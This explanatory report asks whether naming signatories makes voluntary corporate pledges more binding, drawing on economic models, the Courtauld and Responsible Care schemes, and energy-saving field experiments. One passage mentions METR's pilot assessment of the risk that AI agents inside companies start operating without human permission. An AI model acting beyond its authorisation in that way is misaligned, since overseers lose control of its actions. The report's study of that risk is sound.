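# Does publicly naming signatories make voluntary corporate pledges more binding?

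## What named, aggregate and anonymous pledges are, and what "more binding" means

A voluntary corporate pledge is a promise to do something that no law requires, such as emitting less carbon, paying a living wage, or testing an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Some companies make such promises alone, while others sign an agreement with a government, answer an open challenge from a public agency, or adopt their trade association's code. *Scoping Review of Evaluations of Voluntary Agreements Between Government and Business* (Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues, 2012) covers 36 agreements with governments. Officials often chose them because they seemed quicker and cheaper than legislation, and companies often joined to avoid legislation.

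The worry about voluntary pledges is that companies face few consequences for breaking them. One possible remedy is to publish each pledge with the companies' names, so that everyone knows who promised what. The question here is whether that makes companies more likely to keep their word.

Suppose Alder Dairies pledges that by 2030 it will cut the water it uses per litre of milk by 20 per cent from the 2025 level, and its trade association pledges that its members, taken together, will make the same cut. The association has four members of equal size. If three cut their water use per litre by 30 per cent and Alder's rises by 10 per cent, the association meets its pledge exactly, but Alder breaks its own. Someone who saw only the association's pledge and total could not tell that Alder had missed the target.

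The American chemical industry has made commitments resembling both named and aggregate pledges. In July 1997 Fred Krupp, who ran the campaigning group Environmental Defense Fund, asked the heads of the 100 largest US chemical manufacturers to complete basic health tests on their high-volume chemicals by the start of 2000. He argued that two decades of laws and industry-wide efforts had achieved very little and asked for "a direct, time-specific commitment by each company itself". Four months later, the group's *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997) reported both acceptances and refusals. An industry-wide programme followed, and the president of the chemical trade association spoke for it in the group's *Industry Commits To Screen 2,000 High-Volume Chemicals For Hazards*.

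Alder's own promise is a named pledge because its text and signatories are public, so anyone can tell which company made it. The association's is an aggregate pledge, meaning that it is made by a group or measured for one, and outsiders can check only the group's total. In a large real example from May 2010, sixteen food and drink companies pledged to remove 1.5 trillion calories a year from the American market by the end of 2015, compared with 2007. The companies were well known, but the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Food Companies' Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet* (2013) explains that they made the pledge collectively, so the figure applied to all sixteen together. An anonymous pledge is reported without the company's identity. Results can be anonymous too, as when a survey mentions that "a large retailer" missed its target.

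### Names on the promise and names on the results

A scheme can easily publish who signed a pledge without company-level reporting, which means publishing how each signatory then performed.

The clearest case is the Courtauld Commitment, a British agreement on food waste, greenhouse gases and water use in the food industry. Companies sign up to collective targets, set their own targets and measure their own results. The charity that runs the scheme, WRAP, promises in its *Courtauld Delivery Signatories* that it "will not publish data on any individual signatory". During an earlier phase of the scheme, a parliamentary committee recommended forcing businesses to reveal their food waste figures. According to Resource Media's *Courtauld 2025 annual review details first year waste successes*, the government answered that anonymous data would do more to encourage collective action. There is a serious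 argument for pooling results, since companies may share more and try more if nobody can use their figures against them.

Other schemes have also named their members but pooled their results. UNFCCC (2023) summarised the plans of 42 signatories to the UN climate secretariat's fashion industry charter. It reported, for example, that more than 80 per cent had chosen a target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which vets corporate climate goals. Readers cannot tell from that percentage which brands had done so. Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct, began the same way.

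Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* ranks industry codes by how far an outsider can trust that action will follow. In rising order, members declare their commitment, establish a policy, set targets, audit their performance, and publish the results. A public list of signatories puts a scheme on the first step, but most of what people hope for from naming happens at the top of this scale.

Assessments of AI developers have been published both company by company and in aggregate. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), outside researchers scored each of sixteen named companies on eight commitments announced in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating without human permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part by name. Each received a private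 report, and the public received one report about the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that the companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, could leave silently before approving the use of that information, and could expect METR to avoid inviting comparisons between them. Both exercises involved third-party verification, a check by someone other than the company or its trade association, so such verification does not guarantee that the public finds out how each company did.

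### What "binding" covers

A promise is legally binding if a court will enforce it. This report uses the word more broadly, so that a pledge is binding to the extent that it changes what the company does. It might do this through the company's reputation, its business partners, or the law.

In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) treat a voluntary programme as a club whose members behave better than the law demands and in return get a good reputation that non-members cannot use. This arrangement can fail if companies enjoy the reputation without doing the work, or if customers, lenders or regulators don't reward the companies that did it. Some schemes make the threat to reputation explicit. Bryden and colleagues report that under one Japanese city's environmental agreement, a company that committed a minor breach got a warning the first time and a public announcement the second.

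Business consequences are more concrete. Nash describes American trade associations that began to require suppliers and distributors to follow their codes as a condition of trade. Under the chemical distributors' code, members are to stop dealing with customers whose practices are inconsistent with it. A company subject to these rules risks losing orders as well as damaging its reputation.

The term "legally enforceable" applies only to pledges backed by law, though the original promise can be entirely voluntary. The Data Privacy Framework lets American companies receive personal data from Europe if they publicly commit to a set of privacy principles. Under those principles, which the UK government has published, the decision to enter is "entirely voluntary" but "effective compliance is compulsory". The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a breach as an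 unfair or deceptive practice. The law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) that the same power covers the safety pledges AI companies made at the White House.

The three do not always occur together. A pledge with no legal force may still change how a company behaves if its customers are nervous, and a legally enforceable one may change nothing if no regulator checks compliance. The line between voluntary and compulsory is not very firm either. In Britain, companies that agreed to certain environmental actions got back 80 per cent of a tax on energy, and lost the rebate for at least two years if they failed to comply. Bryden and colleagues reasonably doubt that agreements with so much money attached are really voluntary.

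### Counting kept promises

The simplest measure is the keep rate, the share of promises due by a given date that companies kept. It depends on how a study treats lapsed pledges, which drop out of sight without anyone reporting them as met, missed or withdrawn. Suppose twenty promises fell due in 2030, of which companies met twelve and missed four, and the other four lapsed. The keep rate is 60 per cent (twelve of twenty) if the lapsed pledges are counted and 75 per cent (twelve of sixteen) if they are left out. Lu (2025), in research on corporate emissions targets that ended in 2020, counted failed targets separately from those that had "disappeared". A study that ignores lapsed pledges will probably make companies look more reliable than they are.

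Lapsed pledges are hard to see unless someone keeps a list. A pledge register is a public record of each promise, who made it, when it falls due and what became of it. The Data Privacy Framework has something close to one. According to the Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the US Department of Commerce publishes the list of participating companies, requires them to certify again every year, and keeps a separate public record of the companies it has removed and why. If a company lets its certification run out, officials ask whether it means to return or withdraw, and it must answer.

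A deeper weakness of the keep rate is that it can be high for easy promises that bind nobody. Bryden and colleagues describe a British energy agreement with the chemical industry that began in 1997 but measured progress from 1990, so the companies were already halfway to the target when it started. A Canadian agreement on vehicle emissions set its target against a forecast, and depending on how the baseline was drawn, the industry could have met the target without doing anything new.

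For that reason evaluators also ask how much a company changed compared with what it would have done anyway. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* describes three comparisons, in order of increasing difficulty. Evaluators can compare results with an earlier year, with an estimate of what would have happened without the programme, or with what another policy, such as a regulation, would have achieved. The first tends to overstate the programme's effect. Finding out whether a pledge was binding requires the second.

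### Why the raw comparison misleads

A simple comparison of how often companies keep named and aggregate pledges would mean very little.

Companies choose whether to sign a pledge, which makes its effect hard to measure. In 1999 the mayor of Tucson, Arizona, invited local businesses to pledge to pay a living wage. The city promised to publish the list of participants but never did. Of 18,632 eligible businesses, 111 joined, and 99.4 per cent of the signatories' employees already earned that much, in a city where 40 per cent of jobs paid less. Anyone who compared the signatories with other businesses would have found much better pay among the signatories, but the pledge would have caused almost none of the difference. This is a selection effect, a difference that arises because different kinds of company sign, not because signing changes them.

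Selection can also make a programme look less effective than it is. A Mexican environmental agreement offered signatories two years without penalties for breaking existing law, and companies fined in the previous four years were three times as likely to join. Signatories started with worse compliance records than other companies, so a raw comparison would have made the agreement look useless even if it had helped. Harrison suspects that selection more often makes modern programmes, which offer public recognition instead of subsidies and are open to companies that have already made the required changes, look better than they are.

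Named pledges are also easier to study than aggregate ones. A researcher who knows which company made a promice can read its annual reports and interview its staff, and so will find failures as well as successes. When an association makes the promise, its own account may be the only source. In a German agreement on scrapping old cars, the industry group said it was meeting its targets but gave examples instead of industry-wide figures. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require companies to report their monitoring results and 47 required no monitoring. Named pledges could therefore have the lower recorded success rate simply because it is easier to find out when companies break them.

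Nobody can observe the same company both signing and not signing, so researchers look for a comparison group. *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* (2008) covers work by Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih on two American climate programmes. They point out that firms with more room to cut emissions are more likely to join, and they used confidential census data to build a comparison group of manufacturers. A widely used method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group that it did not. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) explains the method with a famous example, in which the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in April 1992, with employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania, before and after the rise.

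The arithmetic is short. Suppose that dairies which signed a named pledge used 5.0 litres of water per litre of milk in 2025 and 4.0 in 2030, while dairies which signed nothing went from 6.0 to 5.3. The signatories cut their use by 20 per cent, so they kept their promise. But the others improved too, by 0.7 litres, and the difference-in-differences estimate is what is left after subtracting that:

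(5.0 − 4.0) − (6.0 − 5.3) = 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 litres

Comparing the two groups only in 2030 would have attributed 1.3 litres to the pledge. The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as the signatories' more modern plants, because that difference is present both before and after.

This comparison assumes what economists call parallel trends, meaning that without the pledge, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If Alder signed because it had already ordered a water-recycling plant, its use was going to fall faster anyway, and selection explains part or all of the 0.3 litres. Comparing large dairies with large dairies and small with small partly fixes this, because trends then need to match only among similar companies; *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) gives the formal version. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) works out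 exactly when the assumption holds. It shows that the more freedom a researcher allows in how companies decide to take part, the more the researcher must assume about how the companies' results would have changed over time. This matters a lot for pledges, since companies presumably sign with their own plans in view.

The dairy comparison also can't isolate the effect of naming, because it compares companies that signed a named pledge with companies that signed nothing. That would require comparing named and unnamed companies that made the same promise, ideally ones that did not choose which group they were in.

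Researchers have studied this in several ways. Controlled experiments can randomly assign people to promise in public or in private, which removes selection effects, but the setting is some distance from corporate life. Garment factories provide a natural experiment because their names were public, then hidden, then public again. Pollution and climate programmes allow comparisons between company figures and industry totals, and follow-up studies track published climate targets to their due dates. Legal cases show when a broken promise leads to a penalty, and audits of AI developers check pledges that are only a few years old. Most of this evidence tests the effect of publishing named companies' performance. Direct tests of a public list of signatories, with everything else held the same, are much rarer, so the case for publishing signatures alone rests partly on inference.

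## Theory: why a name might bind a company, and why it might not

The inference from a published signature to a kept promise goes like this. A company has signed a pledge, and keeping it will cost an amount c. If the company breaks it, there is a chance p that somebody notices. If somebody does, there is a chance q that they trace the breach to this company instead of blaming the industry in general. If they trace it, the company loses S, which could include lost customers, dearer loans or a fine. A company that thinks only about money keeps its promise when

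c < p × q × S

Naming raises q, which is 1 or close to it for a named pledge and small for an aggregate one, where outsiders see only the total. Naming does not by itself raise p or S. A journalist who knows which company made the promise knows whose annual report to check, but someone still has to check it, and someone has to care about what it shows.

Suppose, for illustration, that Alder Dairies would spend $5m to keep its water pledge and lose $40m if the public learned it had broken the pledge. Suppose also that there is an even chance someone would notice a breach.

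- If Alder made the pledge in its own name, the expected loss from breaking it is 0.5 × 1 × $40m = $20m. That is more than $5m, so Alder keeps its promise.
- If Alder's association made the pledge for twenty similar members, and outsiders can't tell which of them failed, the expected loss is 0.5 × 1/20 × $40m = $1m. Alder breaks the promise.
- If the pledge carries Alder's name but the chance that someone notices falls to 0.034, the expected loss is 0.034 × 1 × $40m = $1.36m. Alder breaks the promise again.

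The 0.034 comes from Lu's research on corporate climate targets, in which 3 of the 88 missed targets drew press coverage. It is probably too low an estimate of p, since lenders and business customers can notice a missed target without press coverage. But Alder's named pledge stops binding once p falls below one in eight (5/40), so p would have to be more than three times as high as 0.034 to change the conclusion.

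Group size also matters. With p at 0.5, Alder keeps an aggregate pledge if q is above one quarter, which means an association of three members or fewer. Under these assumptions, an aggregate pledge can bind three large companies, while a named pledge may bind no one if nobody checks whether it is kept.

### Free riding on a shared reputation

Companies in some industries have good reason to make promises together, because an accident at one company can hurt even a well-run competitor. In the early 1980s Dow Canada, a chemical manufacturer, measured public opinion of the company at different distances from its plants. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, people within six kilometres had specific opinions about Dow, while those farther away saw it as they saw the chemical industry in general. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*,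 report that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, a decade that included the Bhopal disaster, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people.

A shared reputation gives every company a reason to want the others to behave well and much less reason to behave well itself. Suppose all twenty dairies are in Alder's position and all of them break the aggregate pledge. Each breach costs the industry an expected $20m, spread evenly, so each dairy loses $1m for its own breach and $19m for everyone else's. Each saves $5m but loses $20m, so each would have been $15m better off if all had kept the promise. Even so, no dairy gains by being the only one to keep it, because it would spend $5m to avoid a loss of $1m, a problem economists call free riding.

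Very large companies are a partial exception. Delmas and Keller (2005) cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that some firms will pay for a shared benefit whatever others do, if they get enough of it themselves. King and Lenox give the example of the chemical company Du Pont, because much of the industry's reputation was in effect its own. In the dairy example, a company that bore more than a quarter of the industry's losses would keep the aggregate pledge out of self-interest.

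Naming each company's promise reduces free riding but may not remove it. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and Peng) finds that after a high-profile environmental lawsuit against an industry leader, other companies in the industry also attract more negative reports about their environmental record. Some of the blame spread even though everybody knew which company was in court.

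### Whether peer pressure is enough

Scholars disagree about whether an industry code can overcome free riding without formal penalties, and King and Lenox set out both positions. Many economists expect such codes to fail in two ways. If the industry association can't keep bad performers out, they will join to disguise their records. If it can't observe and enforce performance, members will adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive part.

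Other scholars think informal pressure can be enough to make companies keep their pledges. An association can embarrass a lagging member in front of other chief executives, even in private. Membership can also change what managers regard as normal, and meetings can spread cheaper ways to meet the pledge. In the inequality, embarrassment is a form of S, and shared know-how lowers c. New norms may lead managers to keep a promise even when the inequality favors breaking it.

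This is the best theoretical defence of schemes that publish pooled results, such as the Courtauld Commitment. Outsiders may see only a total, but if members see one another's figures, q is 1 among members. Canada's chemical association organised regional groups of company leaders partly to pressure laggards in this way.

The strength of that pressure depends on what members can see of one another's conduct and what they can do about it. American chemical companies assessed their own progress under Responsible Care each year, with no compulsory outside check, so their peers had to rely largely on a laggard's own account. Antitrust law also limited the penalties competitors could impose. A board member of the trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The American nuclear industry's association, by contrast, twice passed its own assessments to the federal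 regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Peer pressure probably works better when peers can call in someone with legal powers.

King and Lenox's data on Responsible Care supported the economists' view. Potoski and Prakash add that some companies break promises because they lack the staff or knowledge to keep them, an explanation neither side stresses. This is most likely among small suppliers that join a programme because a big customer insisted. Publishing their names would hurt them without making them more able to comply, and training would probably do more good.

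### What outsiders need to see

The size of S depends on what a company gains from being a member in good standing. Van 't Veld and Kotchen analyse this formally in a 2010 paper, also called *Green Clubs*. In their model, a company can make a product in the ordinary way or in a cleaner, more expensive way. Shoppers can't tell which it used, so they pay extra only if a certification programme, or club, vouches for the company. A member that cheats gets the higher price without the extra cost. The club catches it with probability p and then expels it for good.

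The penalty for cheating is therefore the loss of all future profit from membership. If inspections come at the end of each year, a company has reason to stay honest when c ≤ p × S, where c is the yearly saving from cheating and S is today's value of those future profits. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, membership has to bring in $2m a year, after all costs, for S to be $40m. If p is only 0.034 and cheating saves $5m a year, membership would have to bring in about $7.4m a year to keep a company honest.

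The condition contains no q because the club's members are already public, and any breach the club finds belongs to a known company. In the model, the outcome depends on whether shoppers also learn of expulsions. If they don't, and anyone may join, new members keep arriving as long as membership is profitable. This raises the club's running costs per member and reduces the profit that kept everyone honest, until cheating becomes more profitable than complying. Shoppers foresee this and refuse to pay extra, so the club works only if it catches every cheat. If shoppers do learn of expulsions, companies stop joining before that point because they know that a wave of cheating and expulsions would drive customers away. The club can then survive with imperfect inspections.

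The model assumes identical companies and unusually perceptive shoppers, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect. But it gives a clear reason to think that a list of members does little unless the public also hears which members failed.

Associations are often reluctant to supply that information. At the time of King and Lenox's study, the American chemical association had not expelled any company for failing to meet Responsible Care's requirements. Canada's had asked one company to leave because it had not done the required public outreach. According to Moffet and colleagues, keeping a violator damages the scheme's credibility, but expelling it means losing any influence over a company whose next accident will hurt everyone.

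Potoski and Prakash point out that customers and investors can free ride too, by leaving others to pay more for the cleaner product. Customers and investors may also punish companies that stay out of a programme without rewarding those that join. A company in that position has more reason to sign a pledge than to keep it.

### How naming could backfire

The argument so far assumes that the company has already signed. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, treat joining and complying as separate decisions, and naming affects both. A company will sign if the credit it gets for signing is worth more than the cost c of keeping the promise or the expected loss from breaking it, whichever is smaller. The table extends the dairy example, with c still at $5m, to one company whose credit for signing is worth $3m and another whose credit is worth $6m.

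| Pledge | Expected loss from breaking it | Signing is worth $3m | Signing is worth $6m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named, p = 0.5 | $20m | Does not sign | Signs and keeps it |
| Aggregate, 20 members, p = 0.5 | $1m | Signs and breaks it | Signs and breaks it |
| Named, p = 0.034 | $1.36m | Signs and breaks it | Signs and breaks it |

Moving from the aggregate pledge to the closely watched named one raises the share of pledges kept from zero to 100 per cent, but only one of the two companies changes how much water it uses. The other, which would have broken the aggregate pledge, doesn't sign the named one. An organiser can discourage this by publishing refusals as well as signatures, as the Environmental Defense Fund did with chemical makers, because staying out can then harm a company's reputation too.

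Companies do hesitate for this kind of reason. When Canada's chemical association asked its members' senior executives to sign a statement of principles in 1983, several balked because their lawyers worried that a judge might use it as the standard of proper care after an accident. The association made signing a condition of membership the next year, after a poll showed wide public distrust and after Bhopal. Signing can also attract critics. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) note in *Greenwash* that activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming, and gave less attention to Exxon, a loud sceptic about climate change.

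Scheme organisers therefore face a trade-off between attracting members and upholding standards, which Coglianese and Nash describe in *Government Clubs*. They find that the American government programmes offering the largest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members, and they attribute this to how the agencies designed the programmes. A programme's total effect is the number of participants times the average change each one makes. Five companies that each cut 1,000 tonnes of pollution under a strict named pledge would achieve less than forty that each cut 200 tonnes under a loose one (5,000 tonnes against 8,000), even if companies keep the strict pledge more often.

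A company that wants the credit without the risk can also sign something vague, which lowers p because nobody can show that it broke its word. Responsible Care's pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox observe that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2023) find that after someone sues a similar company over its environmental disclosures, managers on conference calls with investors talk more about the future and less about past results, which is consistent with trying to avoid being sued for misrepresentation. This evidence bears only indirectly on pledges, but it suggests that a stronger threat of punishment can produce more promises and fewer checkable facts.

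Scrutiny might also lead companies to disclose less. Lyon and Maxwell model a company with two activities, each of which either succeeds or fails environmentally. The company's manager may not know the results, and can withhold them but can't lie about them. The company is worth more if the public believes both activities succeeded. An activist sometimes investigates companies that announce a success and nothing else, and punishes any that hid a failure.

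In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a manager who knows of one success and one failure always announces only the success if there is no threat of punishment. This stops once the expected penalty exceeds the most the company could gain by hiding the failure, but not all companies become open. A company with a poor reputation reports both results, because the success is a pleasant surprise and people expected the failure. A company with a good reputation may report neither, because people already expected the success and the failure would do real damage. If the manager has an even chance of knowing how each activity turned out, silence is the better choice once the public puts the chance of success above two thirds. The model covers reports of results, but the reasoning also applies to pledges that lapse, since a well-regarded company that is going to miss its target may stop mentioning it.

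Named pledges may instead attract companies that mostly want the credit. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) ask whether a voluntary programme may let companies take credit for cuts they already expected to make. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, model a company with both economic and political motives that chooses how much to cut and how much to disclose at the same time. Because these are separate choices, a company can look good through its reporting instead of cutting more. The American greenhouse gas registry they studied made this easy, because a company could report only the individual projects that went well and leave out its total emissions. Participants reported reductions while their emissions rose.

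Companies with poor records may gain most from signing. King and Lenox describe membership of a code as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad performers look alike. They also describe it as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can claim it was following accepted practice. The smoke screen works only while outsiders can't measure each member's performance. Company-level reporting removes it by giving them that information, which a list of signatories doesn't provide.

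### What the evidence should show if the theory is right

If the chance of detection matters, people who make the same promise should keep it more often when others can see who made it, and the difference should shrink as that chance falls. Companies' performance should improve when someone publishes their results by name, decline if the names are removed, and recover if they are restored.

The two camps make different predictions about an industry code that has known members, pooled results and no penalties. If peer pressure is enough, members should improve faster than similar companies outside the code. If it isn't, they should do no better, and perhaps worse, because membership protects them from criticism. In that case, an association that later adds outside audits or company-level reporting should see its members improve faster than before.

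Companies will probably often miss climate targets published under their names without much notice, since few people follow the targets to their due dates. Legal enforcement is likely to make companies keep more of their pledges, because a regulator raises both p and S, but it is also likely to make them word those pledges more cautiously. If naming brings serious scrutiny, fewer companies are likely to sign, so a study that finds that companies keep named pledges more often also has to count the companies that chose not to sign.

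## Controlled experiments: promises made in public and in private

Researchers have compared public and private promises mostly on energy use, because saving energy means giving up some comfort and a utility meter shows whether people used less.

### Homeowners who expected to see their names in print

Some of the earliest experiments took place in Iowa in the 1970s, soon after the Arab oil embargo. Cummings and Pallak (1976), in *Commitment and Voluntary Energy Conservation*, describe interviews with homeowners who agreed to try to save energy. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that they would be publicly identified as participants, and told others that they would remain anonymous. A third group had no interview. Over the next month, natural gas use rose less among the homeowners who expected publicity than in either of the other groups. A second experiment had the same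 result for electricity.

Pallak, Cook and Sullivan (1980) report in *Commitment and Energy Conservation* that seven of 212 homeowners refused to take part when telephoned and three more wouldn't sign a release form. About 95 per cent joined, so the results don't depend on a few enthusiasts.

The size of the effect is less clear. CBSM's web summary, *Using Commitment to Reduce Energy Consumption in Iowa City*, puts the saving at 10 to 20 per cent. But the researchers' abstracts describe energy use rising more slowly, rather than falling, so the percentage presumably measures the difference in energy use between the publicity group and the others.

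The researchers then told the homeowners that the study was over and that their names would not appear after all. *Energy conservation through behavioral change* (Abrahamse, 2007), a review of 38 studies, reports that the difference between the groups lasted for six months after the experiment ended. Reputation alone can't easily explain this, because without publication the q in c < p × q × S fell to zero and people had no reputational reason to go on saving energy.

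The prospect of publicity may have made people look closely at their energy use and form habits that they then kept. The National Academies' *Individuals and Households as Energy Users* describes another of Pallak's studies, in which 17 homeowners noted their appliance use twice a day and read their meters every week. After a month they were using 13 per cent less electricity than 16 households that kept no log, and the saving continued for almost a year. The report credits the saving to attention. If attention also explains the results of the publicity experiments, a named pledge might work mainly by getting a company to measure something it had been ignoring, and a private pledge with compulsory measurement might work as well.

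The Iowa researchers never published anyone's name, so they tested only the effect of expecting publicity. A real scheme would have to publish the names as promised.

Later research on promises to save energy has been less encouraging. Abrahamse describes two studies in which households signed a commitment to cut their use by 10 per cent. In one, the saving appeared only after the study period, and in the other only in its first week. Both studies had few households in each group. A larger review of field experiments, *Norms, prices, and commitment* (2022), concludes that the effects of such commitments on energy use are "essentially zero for the most part". The review covers promises in general, so publicity could still make a difference, but it suggests that a promise alone does little.

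### Firms named with and without their results

An experiment in Jackson, Michigan, comes much closer to corporate pledges because the participants were businesses. Shippee and Gregory (1982), in *Public Commitment and Energy Conservation*, picked small local firms at random from the phone book, including florists, bakeries and hardware shops, none with more than 25 employees. They offered 24 owners a university energy-saving programme, and 23 accepted. Every firm received government leaflets and a visit from an energy auditor. The owners knew from the start that only some firms would get publicity, and about six weeks later the researchers told each owner which group the firm was in.

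All the firms had volunteered for the same programme, and none chose whether the public would hear about it, so the design avoids a selection effect.

In March and April 1979, the local daily newspaper ran free full-page advertisements headed "Jackson Thanks You" twice a month. For the group Shippee and Gregory call "mild commitment", the advertisement listed the firms and described the programme. For the "strong commitment" group, it also showed how much gas and electricity each firm had saved. The control group got no advertisement. The mild version resembles a named pledge, and the strong version adds company-level reporting.

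The researchers compared each firm's energy use from March to June with its use in the same months of 1978, and adjusted the gas figures for the weather. They expected the strong version to work best.

| Group | Firms analysed | What the newspaper printed | Change in gas use | Owners' estimate of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 | Nothing | +15% | Not asked |
| Mild | 5 | Names | −30% | About −2% |
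| Strong | 6 | Names and savings | +1% | About −12% |

The strong group differed significantly from both the mild and control groups, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. Electricity use did not differ significantly between the groups. Owners reported turning down the lights they worked by, but few dimmed their display lighting, which brought in customers. Turning down the heating was less risky, since few customers stayed long. Publicity therefore seems to have led only to changes that cost owners little, as expected from the inequality.

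Questionnaires gave some clues to why the strong version did worse. No firm in that group achieved consistent savings, so there was little success to advertise. Many owners said they "quit trying" when their first attempts failed. Others said they "felt trapped" by the publication of their results. Shippee and Gregory suggest that this was reactance, a tendency to resist when others seem to be taking away one's freedom. The "quit trying" answers also fit Potoski and Prakash's point that some companies fail because they don't know how to do better.

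The last column of the table shows how badly owners judged their own performance. They answered on a seven-point scale from a 25 per cent rise to a 25 per cent fall, and the percentages assume evenly spaced points. Owners in the strong group thought they had cut their gas use by about 12 per cent, although it had risen slightly and the newspaper had been printing their savings. Owners in the mild group had cut theirs by 30 per cent but thought they had barely saved anything. Shippee and Gregory suspect that the strong group was defending itself against failure. Anyone relying on the firms' own estimates would have concluded that the strong version worked better.

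The experiment is far too small to settle the question, though. The energy analysis covered only 16 of the 23 firms. It left out five whose bills included the owner's home, one whose owner switched to solar energy, and one that closed. With five firms in a group, one or two can produce most of the result. If all five used the same amount of gas, and two cut their use by 75 per cent while the other three did nothing, the group's average use would fall by 30 per cent. This could easily happen, since owners in the mild group made physical changes to their buildings as well as adjusting their thermostats.

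The groups may not have started out alike either. Shippee and Gregory report no significant difference in gas use in 1978, but a test on so few firms would miss quite a large one. If their percentages come from group averages, dividing each group's average change in units of gas by its percentage change gives a rough starting level. Control firms would have started at about 1.6 units (0.24 ÷ 0.15) and mild firms at about 0.77 (0.23 ÷ 0.30), roughly half as much. In units of gas, the mild group's use fell by about as much as the control group's rose.

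That rise may have come from discouragement, since control owners had heard about the free advertisements before learning that they wouldn't get any. Owners in the mild group may have been responding to a gift, since they got a full page of thanks whatever they did. The programme cost nearly $150 a month per firm, while the average firm in the mild group saved about $75.

Shippee and Gregory studied sixteen small businesses for four months, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that simple public acknowledgement is enough to make firms save energy. Their results still give a reason to doubt that more exposure always makes a promise more binding, especially for small companies that don't know how to improve.

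### Students whose neighbours could see their results

Publishing results worked much better in student housing at the University of California, Los Angeles. Delmas and Lessem (*Saving power to conserve your reputation?*, 2014) put electricity meters in 66 rooms and divided the rooms at random into three groups. After a six-week baseline, two groups could see on a website how much electricity they used for heating and cooling, lights, and plugged-in devices, and got weekly emails comparing them with similar rooms. Five weeks later, rooms in one of these groups also began to appear on posters opposite the lifts. Each week a room got a green sticker if it had used less electricity than the median room of its type and a red one if it had used more.

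The posters cut electricity use by about 1,500 watt-hours a day, or 20 per cent, mostly through less heating and cooling. A student in the poster group explained, "We did not want to attract attention because we were red." The private information alone had no statistically significant effect on total use.

Delmas and Lessem took the posters down after seven weeks but kept sending the private information. The saving was still there in the last five weeks of the experiment, after exams and a holiday. Like the Iowa results, this suggests that publicity can start a habit that continues after the publicity ends.

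The estimates are imprecise, however. The standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the posters of roughly 280 to 2,730 watt-hours saved a day. The interval for private information is wide enough to include a saving as large as that from the posters. The study provides good evidence that public ratings helped, but private feedback may have helped too.

The posters only had an effect on rooms that had initially used more electricity than the median. Rooms with a green sticker already had the best possible rating, so saving more could not improve it. If companies react in the same way, ranking them against the industry median would put pressure on the worst performers but not on the better ones. Delmas and Lessem recommend ratings with several levels for this reason. A pledge with a fixed target has a similar weakness, because a company gets no further credit for exceeding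 it.

Jackson's owners and the Los Angeles students reacted to published results in opposite ways, perhaps because the settings differed. The students got a new rating every week and could see which uses took the most electricity, and one reported earning a green sticker by wearing sweaters. The owners had an audit and some leaflets, and they saw no savings. The samples were small, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

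The students had volunteered for an energy experiment but never promised to save energy, so the posters tested the effect of publishing results without a pledge. The volunteers were more environmentally minded than students who filled in the survey but didn't volunteer. They also lived among people they knew and paid no electricity bills, so anyone who saw a low reading could take it as a sign of virtue instead of thrift.

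### Neighbours who could read the sign-up sheet

*Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reports a much larger experiment on whether visibility makes people sign up in the first place. The researchers worked with Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, on a programme to prevent blackouts. Households that joined let the company turn down their air conditioning remotely when demand was unusually high. Invitations went to 2,413 people in 15 homeowners' associations, and people signed up on a sheet in a shared space, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, and others for a code that neighbours couldn't identify.

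Among the 1,408 residents whose invitation described the programme as a public benefit, 3.0 per cent signed up when the sheets were anonymous and 8.8 per cent when they showed names. Participation nearly tripled, although more than nine in ten people still declined.

The researchers also offered some residents $25 to join, the utility's standard incentive. The 2013 paper's abstract says visibility had over four times the effect of the payment, but its results section says over seven times. *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment*, a version published in a 2014 book, gives "nearly seven times" in both places. That matches the researchers' estimate that the utility would have had to offer $174 to equal the effect of names, since 174 ÷ 25 is just under seven. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the payment raised sign-ups by only about 0.9 percentage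 points.

Visibility raised participation most where people were likely to meet their neighbours again. Participation rose from 4.8 to 11.4 per cent in apartment buildings, but the rise in houses, from 2.4 to 3.8 per cent, was not statistically significant. Among owners it rose from 2.4 to 9.9 per cent, and among renters, who move more often, only from 4.5 to 5.9 per cent. The researchers interpret this as evidence that people were protecting their reputations. The sheets were also easier to see in apartment buildings, so the greater chance of being noticed may explain part of the difference.

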